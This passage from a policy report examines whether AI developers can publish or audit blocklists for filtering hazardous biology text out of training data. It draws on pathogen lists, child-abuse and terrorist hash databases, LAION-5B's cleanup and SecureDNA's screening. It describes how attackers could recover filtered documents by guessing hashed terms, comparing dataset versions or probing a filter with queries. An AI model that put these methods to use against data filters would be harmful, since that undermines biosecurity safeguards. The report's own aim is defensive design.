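The memo is strong evidence that public warnings influenced the group, but it is one man's account and doesn't identify the warnings. Pita and Gunaratna mention a 1997 television appearance in which the US defense secretary, William Cohen, used a bag of sugar to show how little anthrax could kill half of Washington. They also cite George Tenet, a former CIA director, who instead thought al-Qaeda became interested after the cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Both explanations could be true. Osama bin Laden had already called acquiring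 such weapons a religious duty, and Harmouch (2026) describes the ambition as longstanding, so the group might have pursued them without the warnings.

The warnings did not enable al-Qaeda to make a biological weapon. Its programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the scientist it recruited could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax. Zawahiri was wrong to believe that the weapons were easy to make. Claims that a weapon is easy to make can therefore be harmful even when false, because they persuade people to try.

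Zawahiri also wrote that a book had led him to further publications, and he attached a list of them so that Atef could have someone obtain them. The book's bibliography, though meant for honest readers, also helped him choose what to read. A developer's record of removed documents could help someone else in the same way, and it could list many more documents.

### Why governments publish lists of dangerous pathogens

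Governments nevertheless publish lists of the pathogens that worry them, because laboratories and exporters can't follow the rules unless they know which organisms are covered. The United States publishes its list of regulated pathogens and toxins, and the Australia Group, an export-control arrangement among more than forty countries, publishes its own.

These lists probably add little to what an attacker could learn elsewhere. Most of the names are well known, and the lists don't explain how to misuse the organisms or which would be easiest to obtain. By contrast, Zawahiri's group seems to have overlooked a possibility until it came across the warnings he described, which also presented it as easy. There is no good evidence on whether a published pathogen list has ever guided an attacker, but repeating a famous name seems much less risky than revealing an unfamiliar danger.

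Publishing a pathogen list also has a safety benefit that publishing a blocklist does not. Laboratories have to secure the organisms on the list, which makes them harder to get. Filtering a paper out of training data leaves it available online, so a reader who learns of it from the blocklist can download it. The Australian list had the same weakness, because the foreign pages it listed stayed online.

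### How specific a published entry can be

For an AI filter, the more specific a published entry is, the more it helps both critics and attackers:

| Published entry | What a critic can check | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Broad subject, such as virology | Which fields the filter affects | Almost nothing |
| Organism on a public government list | Whether the filter removes ordinary research on it | Little that is new |
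| Topic chosen by experts | Whether the boundary is reasonable | A reason to investigate the topic |
| Search term | Which documents the term catches | A way to find relevant text |
| Address or title | Whether removing that document was a mistake | The document itself |

A developer can measure how much a search term would help a searcher. In the earlier example of 400 million documents, one in 10,000 was hazardous. Suppose a broad term appears in 4 million of them, including 20,000 hazardous ones. Someone who searched for it would have to read about 200 documents to find a hazardous one, which would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each. If a rarer term appears in 500 documents and 250 of them are hazardous, the searcher would need to read about two, which would take 20 minutes.

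The developer could compare each term with words from public regulations and textbooks. Publishing a term that finds hazardous text no better than those words would add little risk. The developer should also test terms in combination, because two broad terms together may single out a small group of papers that neither would alone. The full *Deep Ignorance* blocklist, for example, would need both tests.

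Taxonomies need a different check because a topic can be an attention hazard even if its name is a poor search term. BioTIER's published categories are mostly subjects that biosecurity specialists already discuss in public. Developers should be more careful with topics that are new to public discussion, and should avoid publishing rankings of topics by how easy they are to misuse or how often safeguards miss them.

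A developer can publish fairly detailed criteria for what its filter should keep. For instance, a rule could list vaccine trials, outbreak reports and histories of weapons programmes, with examples of each. Critics could then look for papers that the filter had removed in breach of the rule. The developer could keep the corresponding examples of dangerous text private.

### Finding mistakes without publishing the list

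After the leak, the Australian government looked for ways to make its planned mandatory filter more accountable. Its *Mandatory internet service provider (ISP) filtering* (2009) proposed notifying the owners of foreign sites when the government could identify them, unless the police objected. People who tried to visit a blocked page would see a notice explaining how to request a review. An independent expert would review the process every year, and an industry group might examine the procedures without seeing the list's entries.

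The government later also planned to publish a breakdown of the list by category, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Prohibitions online*. This would have shown that most of the existing list was not child sexual abuse material. But it would not have revealed the mistake about the dentist, because the dentist's site would have been counted in a category like any other entry. AI developers could publish similar figures by subject, language and type of source at little risk, but these would show only what kinds of text a filter removes, not whether the removals are correct.

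An auditor can estimate what share of a filter's removals are mistakes by reading a random sample of them. If a sample of 300 includes no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1 per cent. A hazard filter with a low threshold would do far worse, since most of what it removes may be harmless. The auditor could also report which kinds of harmless text it removes most often. But sampling is a poor way to find a particular mistake. An auditor who checked 100 of the 1,061 Australian entries would have had only about a 9 per cent chance of seeing the dentist's entry.

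Owners are better than others at spotting when a filter has wrongly removed their work. A developer can't write to the owners of millions of web pages, but it could let the owner of a website or journal prove their identity and ask how much of their material the filter removed. A percentage would reveal little about any one paper in a large journal, but it could identify the removed page on a three-page site, so the developer might refuse to answer below a minimum size. It would also have to limit the number of requests, because someone able to submit any text could gradually work out what the filter detects, much as Clayton did with the British system.

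Suzor and colleagues proposed keeping only the addresses of child abuse pages secret and treating the other banned pages like banned films and books, whose titles Australia already published. In *Mandatory filtering minimum legitimacy requirements*, Electronic Frontiers Australia argues that secret censorship is justified only if the material is illegal to possess and identifying it would cause direct harm.

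By that standard, AI developers could keep almost no biology terms secret, because the papers are legal to own. The standard is too strict for them, since a training filter doesn't stop anyone from reading a paper. But a developer could still keep only part of a list secret, by publishing the terms that add little to an ordinary search and letting auditors examine the rest. Readers would know that some terms were missing, but not which ones, and the secret part would be small enough for a few experts to review in full.

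## Shared fingerprints of abuse and terrorist material, and the cleaning of LAION-5B

Companies that look for known images of child sexual abuse exchange lists of hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from a file. A company hashes each picture on its servers and compares the result with the list, so it can recognise an illegal image without receiving a copy. A leaked list of hashes reveals much less than a leaked list of web addresses, which leads straight to the pages on it. Internet companies share hashes of terrorist videos in the same way, and AI developers now use hash lists to clean their training data.

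### Exact copies and near copies

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, identifies exact copies of a file. Changing one pixel of a picture gives it a completely different hash, so a match is very reliable, but the method misses copies that a website has resized or saved in another format.

A perceptual hash depends on how a picture looks, so similar pictures get similar hashes. The best-known kind is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. Many perceptual hashes are strings of ones and zeros, which a program can compare position by position. For two pictures *x* and *y* with hashes of *k* bits, where *h<sub>i</sub>* is the bit in position *i*, the difference is:

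*δ*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*k*) × Σ |*h<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) − *h<sub>i</sub>*(*y*)|

The difference between two hashes is the share of positions in which they differ. Two 256-bit hashes that differ in 16 places have a difference of 16/256, or 6.25 per cent. The program reports a match if the difference is below a threshold that the company chooses. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. In a collection of 5.8 billion pictures, a program that wrongly flagged one in a million would produce 5,800 false alarms.

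*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) showed that perceptual hashes can leak information about the original image, although organisations often describe hashes as irreversible. The paper advises handling hashes almost as carefully as the original images.

### Who checks the images and who gets the lists

Possessing child abuse images is a crime in most countries, so outside researchers can't collect them to check whether a list is correct. A few organisations with official backing check the lists instead.

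In the United States this is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which Congress established. American companies must report suspected abuse material to NCMEC once they become aware of it, but using NCMEC's hash list for companies is voluntary. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to that list.

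In Britain, assessors at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) view and grade every image, and a second team checks their work. The IWF also exchanges hashes with a police database. The IWF's *All-time hash data* explains that the gradings are compatible with the laws of several countries and with Interpol's baseline. Material that meets the baseline is illegal in all 196 Interpol member countries. Companies have to join the IWF to get its hash list, and fees depend on a company's size and industry. The foundation now advertises membership to AI developers as a way to keep known abuse images out of training data.

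The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) runs Project Arachnid, a system that searches the web for abuse images and asks hosts to remove them. Project Arachnid's *A world leader in reducing the availability of child sexual abuse material* reports that 18 organisations in 17 countries help to classify what it finds. Companies can use a free online service to compare their files with the centre's fingerprints (hashes). Other hotlines may use the hashes on request, under strict privacy obligations.

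| Organisation | Latest published size | Who uses the list |
|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | Over 12.1 million hashes (end of 2025) | 78 companies |
| IWF | 3,224,085 hashes (end of 2025) | 54 subscribing members |
| C3P | 14 million hashes (March 2024) | Companies, through a checking service; other hotlines, on request |

The lists probably overlap, so their totals can't be added. A leaked list wouldn't work as a directory, because a hash doesn't show where a picture is. But someone who stole a list could check which of their own files match it, which is a good reason to limit the number of recipients.

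### Abuse images in a public dataset

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B as an open dataset for training AI models on pictures and their captions. It has about 5.85 billion entries, each with a link to a picture on the public web. The dataset doesn't include the pictures themselves, so anyone training a model has to download them from the links. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, helped pay for LAION-5B, and Stable Diffusion was trained on part of it.

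LAION had filtered the links for illegal material before releasing them. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, tested how well this had worked. He used PhotoDNA and cryptographic hashes to find known images, and other software to find candidates not on any list. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that he found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse content. They reported the addresses to NCMEC and C3P, which began to get the images taken down.

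LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It could not recall existing copies, but it urged everyone who had one to delete it or remove the suspected links. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset to train a model had illegal images, unless they had taken extraordinary steps to avoid them.

LAION and Stanford disagreed about how Stanford should have announced its findings. In its account of the clean-up, LAION (2024) complained that it heard about the report from Bloomberg journalists only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It argued that researchers should tell an affected organisation first, as they do with security flaws. The complaint seems fair, because the announcement was an attention hazard for as long as the dataset was online, and Stanford could easily have given a few days' private warning.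 Still, Stanford had contacted the organisations that could get the images themselves removed, which protects people from every copy of the dataset. The problem was also not entirely unexpected to LAION, since 404 Media found public chats from 2021 in which its leaders discussed the possibility of abuse images in their datasets.

### How LAION found the links

LAION needed to identify the illegal images without downloading them. It could do so because in early 2023 it had computed cryptographic hashes for the dataset's pictures, to detect whether someone had since replaced the picture behind a link. It compared these hashes with lists from three sources, so nobody had to open a suspected link:

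| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matching links |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The lists produced 2,861 matches in total, but some links matched more than one list, so LAION counted 2,236 different links. At most 1,147 of these matched the IWF and C3P lists. The other 1,089 or more, almost half, matched only Thiel's short list. The most likely explanation is that LAION could match only exact copies, whereas Thiel had searched this dataset with perceptual hashes and other tools and could supply exact hashes of the altered copies he found. A developer who relied only on the hotlines' exact hashes might miss a large share of the known images in a similar dataset.

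LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to potential abuse material known to its partners. It notes that many are probably dead, since hotlines work to get known images taken down. Thiel had found about 1,000 working links, which suggests that over 1,200 of the 2,236 no longer worked. But LAION is too confident in this bound, because altered copies of known images would not have matched, nor would abuse images that no hotline had yet seen.

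### Comparing the old and new versions

In August 2024 LAION reissued the dataset as Re-LAION-5B. Many people still had the original, so if LAION had removed only the 2,236 links to suspected abuse material, they could have found those links by comparing the two versions. O'Brien and colleagues later avoided the same problem by not releasing their filtered data.

LAION hid those 2,236 links by removing them along with other entries that its sexual-content filters and keyword lists had marked as suspicious. It removed about 65 million entries in total, or 1.1 per cent of the dataset, so the links are only about one in 29,000 of them. A second, stricter version omits 176 million entries, including most of the adult content. LAION put both versions behind a form on Hugging Face that asks for the applicant's affiliation.

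LAION considers it safe to compare an old copy of the dataset with the cleaned one, and encourages people to do so. They can then identify the missing entries and delete them all, without downloading the whole dataset again or learning which of the deleted links were dangerous. LAION suggests that organisations could publish hash lists in the same way, by mixing the real hashes with a huge number of irrelevant ones.

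This was a sensible solution for a dataset of this size. Losing 1.1 per cent of the pictures hardly affects a model, and the danger declines as hosts take the images down. It also let LAION help people who had copied the dataset, whom it could not identify because the dataset was open. However, nobody seems to have published an independent test of how well the removed links are hidden, and one would be hard to do legally or safely.

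### A million false alarms

Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic now check training data for abuse images before using it, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Amazon's results show that a loose matching threshold can badly mislead people.

In 2025 Amazon removed 1,098,047 possible abuse images from data it had gathered for its AI models and reported them to NCMEC. It told Bloomberg that it deliberately used an over-inclusive threshold, which produced many false positives. After human review, Amazon (2026) disclosed in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley that it had confirmed only 4,376 of the images as abuse material and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. The precision was about 0.4 per cent.

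This threshold was reasonable for cleaning a dataset, because Amazon lost only about a million harmless pictures from a huge collection. But Amazon also reported the matches to NCMEC as suspected crimes. NCMEC could not use the reports, because they contained almost no information about where the pictures had come from. NCMEC learned about the false positives only in January 2026, shortly before Bloomberg's article.

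The reports also misled the public. Amazon had marked them with NCMEC's checkbox for generative AI, which companies use for several different things. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how journalists and lawmakers believed for half a year that AI was producing large numbers of new abuse images. At least 78 per cent of the reports marked this way in the first half of 2025 came from Amazon, and none of Amazon's involved AI-generated material.

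A developer should therefore separate matches that are reliable enough to share with others from those that only justify removing a file. If a company shared everything its text filter removed, other developers would receive the false alarms along with the dangerous documents, and might not know how low the filter's threshold was.

### The terrorism database

Technology companies share a database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material, a category defined much more vaguely than child abuse material. The database is the main tool of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube launched. GIFCT is now a non-profit with its own staff. Companies sit on its operating board, and an advisory committee includes governments and outside experts.

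The database grew from about 200,000 distinct items in 2019 to 370,000 in 2022, and reached 408,000 in 2024, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* (2025). Each item is a group of nearly identical pictures, videos or texts, so there are more hashes than items, about 2.1 million in 2022. GIFCT had 33 members in 2024, and GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) names Anthropic among seven new members.

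To use the database, a company must meet GIFCT's membership criteria, which include a public commitment to human rights, and then sign an information-sharing agreement (GIFCT, 2022). Governments have no access. When Meta managed the database, some companies that had never joined GIFCT could use it. Five of them lost access when GIFCT took over in 2022.

Unlike the child-protection organisations, GIFCT does not hold the original material. A member finds a video, decides that it fits the criteria, computes the hash and adds a label. GIFCT's staff can't look at the video behind a hash, so they depend on members to check one another.

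Critics objected early on that outsiders couldn't tell what the database contained. Just Security's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism’s ‘Transparency Report’ Raises More Questions* noted in 2019 that 85.5 per cent of the entries were labelled "glorification of terrorist acts", a category vague enough to include news reporting. It called for ongoing outside audits and a way for accredited researchers to see the content. GIFCT has since published more figures, and by 2022 the share with that label had fallen to about 65 per cent. Such figures still don't show whether a particular entry is correct.

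The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warned that one company's mistake could spread to all the others. Its main example is evidence of war crimes. The Syrian Archive, which preserves videos of atrocities, has reported that YouTube removes a great many of them. If YouTube labelled such a video as terrorist content and shared its hash, the video could disappear from several platforms at once.

GIFCT replies that adding a hash to the database does not remove any content. Each member chooses which hashes to use and what to do about a match. Members can also dispute an entry, and the others can see the objection. These safeguards work only if companies have time to review matches, and Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) points out that smaller platforms have less capacity to do so.

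There is little good evidence on how many entries are wrong. By 2022 members had commented on 34,014 hashes, or 1.63 per cent of the total, and about 6 per cent of those comments disputed the entry. GIFCT cautions against applying that figure to the whole database, because members did not choose at random which hashes to comment on. One dispute concerned a music video that was not violent or explicit, and the company that had added its hashes removed them. Several members also reviewed random samples of their entries and reported no significant errors, but they were checking their own decisions. For a small percentage of the hashes, the company had already deleted the original. GIFCT generally keeps such hashes in use, although nobody can confirm that they belong in the database unless the same content turns up again.

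The database's criteria have also widened. At first it covered only groups on a United Nations sanctions list. GIFCT added attackers' own footage in 2019, after a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. It later added manifestos and web addresses. The Global Network Initiative warns of "scope creep" as companies begin to exchange usernames and other signals as well as hashes.

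GIFCT widened its scope partly in response to another criticism, from EFF and others, that the sanctions list consisted mainly of Islamist groups, so mistakes fell most heavily on Muslims and Arabs. GIFCT says the expanded criteria help it address this bias. It is hard to resolve both complaints at once, because covering other kinds of extremism requires either a fairer list, which governments have not agreed on, or broader criteria, which leave more to each company's judgement.

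GIFCT has tried to answer its critics in other ways. It commissioned a human rights assessment, published it in 2021 and has reported its progress on the assessment's 47 recommendations. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes later work with START, an academic consortium that studies terrorism, to make the database more transparent and accurate. A participant in the Global Network Initiative's discussion thought that not using such databases would probably be a greater risk to human rights than using them, particularly for children. That argument is strongest for child abuse images and weaker for material that may be legal.

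### Why fingerprints work less well for text

Only about 200 of the 370,000 items in GIFCT's database in 2022 were texts. They included attackers' manifestos, which suit hashing because sympathisers pass around a particular document. Abuse images suit it too, because every copy harms the person in the picture. Hashing suits technical knowledge less well because the danger comes from the information, which many documents may contain. Removing every copy of one paper does little if a review article, a thesis and a forum post explain the same method.

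Software can recognise near copies of a text by comparing short sequences of words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of three-word sequences in two texts, their similarity is:

similarity = (sequences in both *A* and *B*) / (sequences in either *A* or *B*)

The sentence "Bake the bread for forty minutes until the crust is brown" has nine three-word sequences. Changing "forty" to "fifty" alters three of them. The two versions then share six of twelve distinct sequences, so their similarity is 0.5. In a long document, changing one word would barely lower the similarity. But "Leave the loaf in the oven until it has browned on top" shares no three-word sequence with the original, and neither would a French translation, though a language model could learn how to bake bread from any of them.

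Classifiers can detect reworded text better than fingerprints can, especially if developers train them on several formats, as O'Brien and colleagues did. A list of fingerprints could not replace a classifier, but it could catch some documents that experts have already identified and the classifier misses.

Hashes of public text also conceal much less than hashes of illegal images. Someone with a list of image hashes can't easily identify the pictures without having copies, which are illegal to possess. Web text is legal to download, and many developers filter the same public collections. Anyone with such a collection can hash every document in it and see which are on the list. Publishing the hashes of removed documents would therefore reveal almost as much as publishing their addresses. Hashing a blocklist would not protect it either, because a program could quickly hash every term in a scientific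 dictionary and look for matches.

LAION's method of hiding dangerous entries among harmless ones would also be less effective for text, because a searcher could easily have a language model read the removed documents and pick out the relevant ones. Dangerous documents would be best hidden among harmless ones on closely related subjects, since a model would be less able to tell them apart. But these harmless documents are the ordinary virology and medicine that a developer most wants to keep, so removing more of them would mean losing more useful text. A developer could avoid publishing any list by letting others send encrypted queries to a hidden list, as some screeners of DNA orders do.

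Fingerprints would be more useful for private documents. An organisation with an unpublished forget corpus could give AI developers hashes of its text to help them find and remove leaked copies from training data. Developers would learn little about the corpus from the hashes, provided that each covered a long passage rather than a short phrase that someone could guess. The hashes would complement canary strings like SecureBio's, because they would still match the remaining passages if a thief deleted the strings.

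### No legal definition and no custodian

The child-protection lists depend on laws that define which images are illegal, so analysts in different countries can apply similar standards and companies have little reason to dispute the results. The lists also depend on organisations such as NCMEC, which can hold the images and check them for everyone. Dangerous text mostly lacks both. A published paper on a dangerous virus is usually legal to write, own and share. Experts disagree about which papers a model should not learn from, and no organisation has general authority to decide.

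If AI companies pooled their lists of dangerous documents now, the result would probably resemble GIFCT's database more than NCMEC's. Each company would add documents according to its own policy, and one company's mistake could remove a vaccine paper from the training data of many models. Human review of matches would be less likely than on a social network, because a training set has hundreds of millions of documents and no users to appeal removals. The list might also expand to other subjects, because governments that wanted those subjects kept out of AI models would find it easier to press for additions to a shared list than to persuade each company separately.

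Public papers are easier to audit than terrorist videos because the originals usually remain available. An auditor with the list could look up any entry years later and judge whether it belonged there. Companies could agree that an entry takes effect only after experts from a second organisation confirm it, and that it expires unless someone renews it. They could also record how each company found the document, so that a match from a loose filter would carry less weight than an expert's decision.

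A custodian with biological expertise could do this checking, as NCMEC does for images. NCMEC's analysts can justify an entry by describing what a picture shows, and the description does not help anyone abuse a child. But a custodian of dangerous papers would have to record why each paper matters, and those records would create the same attention hazard as labelling instructions.

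## DNA synthesis screening: checking orders without revealing the list of hazards

Some companies that make DNA to order can check orders against a list of dangerous sequences without seeing the list or showing the orders to whoever maintains it. Customers send a sequence as text, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's units (nucleotides), and the company ships the finished molecule. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, voluntarily screen an estimated 80 per cent of world production. Companies compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that they also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

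In early 2024 no country legally required synthesis screening, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024). *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports that Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have put forward guidance or legislation on screening.

Both the order and the list of hazards are sensitive. A customer's sequence may be a trade secret, and DNA companies generally promise in their contracts not to show it to third parties. Most regulated pathogens are public knowledge, but readers would infer from an entry for a newly discovered threat that specialists take it seriously. MIT Media Lab, where some designers of the SecureDNA screening system work, warns that a public list gives attackers "blueprints and a credible incentive to use them". Someone who knew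 exactly which altered versions of a sequence the list covers could also look for one it misses.

### How SecureDNA compares two secrets

The SecureDNA Foundation, a Swiss non-profit, launched its free screening system in late 2022. To build the list, its designers cut each controlled sequence into short overlapping pieces, the shortest 30 nucleotides long. For some pieces they add altered versions that would probably still work. They then remove every piece that also occurs in a known harmless sequence:

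protected list = (controlled pieces + altered versions) − pieces found in harmless sequences

Comparing hashed pieces of an order with a hashed copy of this list would not keep the list secret. The pieces are so short that anyone with the hashes could uncover them by guessing, as with a hashed blocklist. SecureDNA therefore uses a hash that depends on a key, a secret number that it keeps from both the DNA company and the database.

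The company gets its hashes through an oblivious function, a calculation in which one party supplies the input, another supplies the key, and neither learns what the other supplied. In a simplified example, if a piece of DNA has the fingerprint 5 and the key is 2, the company needs 5², which is 25.

1. The company picks a random number, say 3, and disguises the fingerprint by computing 5³ = 125.
2. It sends 125 to a key server, which squares it and returns 15,625.
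3. The company removes its disguise by taking the cube root, and gets 25.
4. It sends 25 to the database, which looks for 25 in its table of hashed hazards and reports whether it is there.

With numbers this small, either side could easily work out the other's secret. The real system uses arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to work backwards to the secrets. For a fingerprint *M*, a random number *r* and a key *k*, the company sends *M<sup>r</sup>*, receives *M<sup>rk</sup>* and recovers *M<sup>k</sup>*.

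A single key server would be an obvious target, so the designers divided the key among five servers, any three of which can do the calculation. The key is like the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each server's share is like one point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two, so two shares don't reveal the key. The servers never pool their shares. Each applies its own to the disguised fingerprint, and the company combines the results. The system changes the key every week or two, so an intruder would have to control three servers within that time.

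| What an attacker controls | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|
| One or two key servers | Nothing about the key, the orders or the list |
| Three key servers at the same time | The key, which allows guesses about orders and the list |
| The database server | The hashed list, the length of each order and which pieces match |
| A DNA company | Its own customers' orders and whether they match |

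One dishonest key server could still make the screening miss a dangerous piece by returning the wrong hash, which would not match the list. Baum, Berlips and colleagues, in *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations*, describe a remedy that SecureDNA now uses. The synthesis company adds one extra item to each batch, chosen so that the correct answers multiply to a number it can calculate independently. In their tests, this added less than 5 per cent to the computing.

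### Speed and errors

A typical check finishes faster than most web pages load. In one demonstration, the system screened 40 million nucleotides in under ten minutes, and the customer's share of the computing came to 61 cents. Baum and colleagues estimate that running the servers costs the foundation $15,000 to $30,000 a year.

The team also ran the system on real orders for over 150,000 genes and shorter pieces from American, European and Chinese companies. It would have recommended refusing 0.272 per cent of them until the customer proved they were authorised. Thirty of these refusals, or 0.019 per cent of the total, were false alarms involving unlisted relatives of controlled viruses, so about 93 per cent of the refusals were correct. The team estimates that worldwide use would produce about four wrong refusals a day. It found no controlled sequence that the system had missed.

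The results are impressive, but one of them was almost guaranteed. Baum and colleagues stress that no sequence already in the public gene database caused a false alarm, yet they had used that database to remove harmless pieces from the list. The test also used ordinary orders, which contain few deliberate attempts at evasion, so it shows little about how often the system would miss one.

### How much the secrecy matters

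Scientists could in principle add a new threat to the list without the servers' operators, or even one another, learning what it was. An earlier version of the paper, by Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), said that "by design, no one" knows the full list of hazards. This was mainly a plan for the future, because at the time every entry was a public hazard and the foundation's staff kept the list up to date.

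Outside experts later found a weakness in the system without breaking its cryptography. The servers could not reliably verify who was contacting them, according to *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025). An attacker who controlled one server could pose as an honest DNA company and get round the limits on queries, and would probably have learned some entries on the list. Sherman and colleagues rated the risk as low, and version 1.1.0 of the software fixed the flaw.

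SecureDNA's team replied that keeping the list secret was not very important, because public documents already describe most known hazards, and that secrecy mattered mainly for the few new ones. The team also said that it relied chiefly on monitoring with unpublished software to catch suspicious queries. Sherman and colleagues still considered secrecy an important goal, and pointed out that a much simpler design would be enough if the list did not have to be secret.

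A list that nobody can read is also hard to audit. This is less of a problem when screening DNA orders than when filtering training data, because a customer whose order is refused learns of it immediately and can challenge the decision.

### The case for an open list

Wheeler and colleagues helped design the Common Mechanism, a free screening program, and planned to publish both its code and the initial versions of its databases. Publishing the list reveals little, because the program draws on public sources and flags only sequences from pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate. A DNA company can run the program on its own computers, which protects customers' secrets without cryptography.

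Wheeler and colleagues argue that openness makes the program easier to trust across borders. Other countries were wary of several screening tools funded by the American government because the tools had links to defence and intelligence agencies and their development was closed. Anyone can inspect an open program to confirm that it sends no data elsewhere and flags nothing unexpected.

An open list cannot include threats that its makers want to keep secret. However, companies can add their own databases to the Common Mechanism, which lets them combine a public baseline with a small private supplement. A partly published blocklist could work the same way.

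### A custodian for a sensitive paper

SecureDNA checks DNA orders against a secret list, but researchers who want to check a scientific result usually need the data itself. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues from several organisations published a paper in *Science* that raised this problem. They found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed some of them, and that updating the software improved detection. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers worked confidentially with DNA companies and others for ten months and delayed publication until the updates were in wide use.

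They then consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint. The team decided to give the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit that also hosts the Common Mechanism.

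Researchers apply to IBBIS for access, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research. Successful applicants sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms. The material comes in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. This procedure is much more extensive than the request form for the WMDP corpus.

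The arrangement has no fixed end. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft's researchers provided an endowment to pay for the programme "in perpetuity", modelled on a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. If 4 per cent were withdrawn each year, every $100,000 of annual costs would need an endowment of $2.5 million.

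Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. The supplementary data for the team's follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), are also available only through IBBIS.

IBBIS is not entirely neutral, because one of its staff, Tessa Alexanian, co-authored both papers. Her involvement helps IBBIS understand the material it guards. But a critic who suspects an error has to request the evidence from an organisation with some stake in the result, so it would be better if the committee's members had no part in the research.

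### Could a hosted service filter training text?

The owner of a hazard classifier could keep the weights on its own servers and score documents that other developers send in. Biosecurity specialists have suggested similar controls for AI tools in biology. Baum and colleagues favour offering protein-design tools through online services that log hazardous designs, and *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiered access. Nobody seems to offer a hosted classifier for filtering weapons knowledge out of pretraining data.

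A developer could run a word search itself, using terms that are safe to share, and upload only the flagged documents. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist, which works similarly, flagged about 34.5 million documents. At about 4 kilobytes each, that many documents would come to some 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The computing for the whole *Deep Ignorance* filtering run would cost less than $6,000, assuming $2 an hour for each chip.

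Large query volumes are a bigger problem for security. SecureDNA can limit each company's queries because no company needs to check more DNA than it can plausibly make. A text-screening service could not set such a tight limit, because honest users need millions of queries to filter their data. It could make probing harder by returning results in large batches and investigating accounts whose submissions don't resemble a normal web collection. It would also have to know who was sending the queries, which is where Sherman and colleagues found SecureDNA to be weak.

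Many AI companies are reluctant even to describe their training data and would refuse to upload it. SecureDNA solved the same problem for DNA companies, but its method tests only whether two pieces are identical. It can still catch altered versions of controlled pieces because its designers could list up to 10 million of them in advance. Text can be reworded in too many ways to list, so oblivious matching, like ordinary fingerprinting, could find only copies of known documents.

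It would be practical for that narrower job. Suppose a program checks one short sequence starting at each word in 400 million documents of 750 words each. That makes 300 billion checks. Baum and colleagues say their present hardware can screen over 4 trillion nucleotides a year, so the job would take about four weeks if each check took as much work as screening one nucleotide. A collection 25 times as large would take nearly two years unless the operators added servers.

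The classifier could also be moved instead of the text. Baum and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant hardware for desktop DNA synthesizers so that the machines cannot run without a valid check. Similarly, a classifier's owner could lend a developer a sealed computer that scores documents on the developer's premises and stops after an agreed number. The text would never leave the building and the weights would be hard to copy, although a skilled attacker with months of physical access might copy them.

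Hosting protects the classifier's weights, but none of these designs hides the results from the developer. A DNA customer already has the sequence and learns only whether it is on the list. A developer who screens a public web collection can identify every document that was removed by comparing the original collection with the clean documents the service returns.

### Could a custodian keep dangerous text?

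A custodian like IBBIS would be easier to set up for text, because a forget corpus is a set of files much like the data behind a scientific paper. Its material could also be in tiers:

| Material | Possible access |
|---|---|
| Methods, error rates and shares of text removed | Public |
| Papers on a broad, less dangerous subject | Named applicants with a stated purpose |
| Labelled dangerous documents | Approved teams, on the custodian's computers |
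| Experts' reasons for their labels | The custodian's own specialists |

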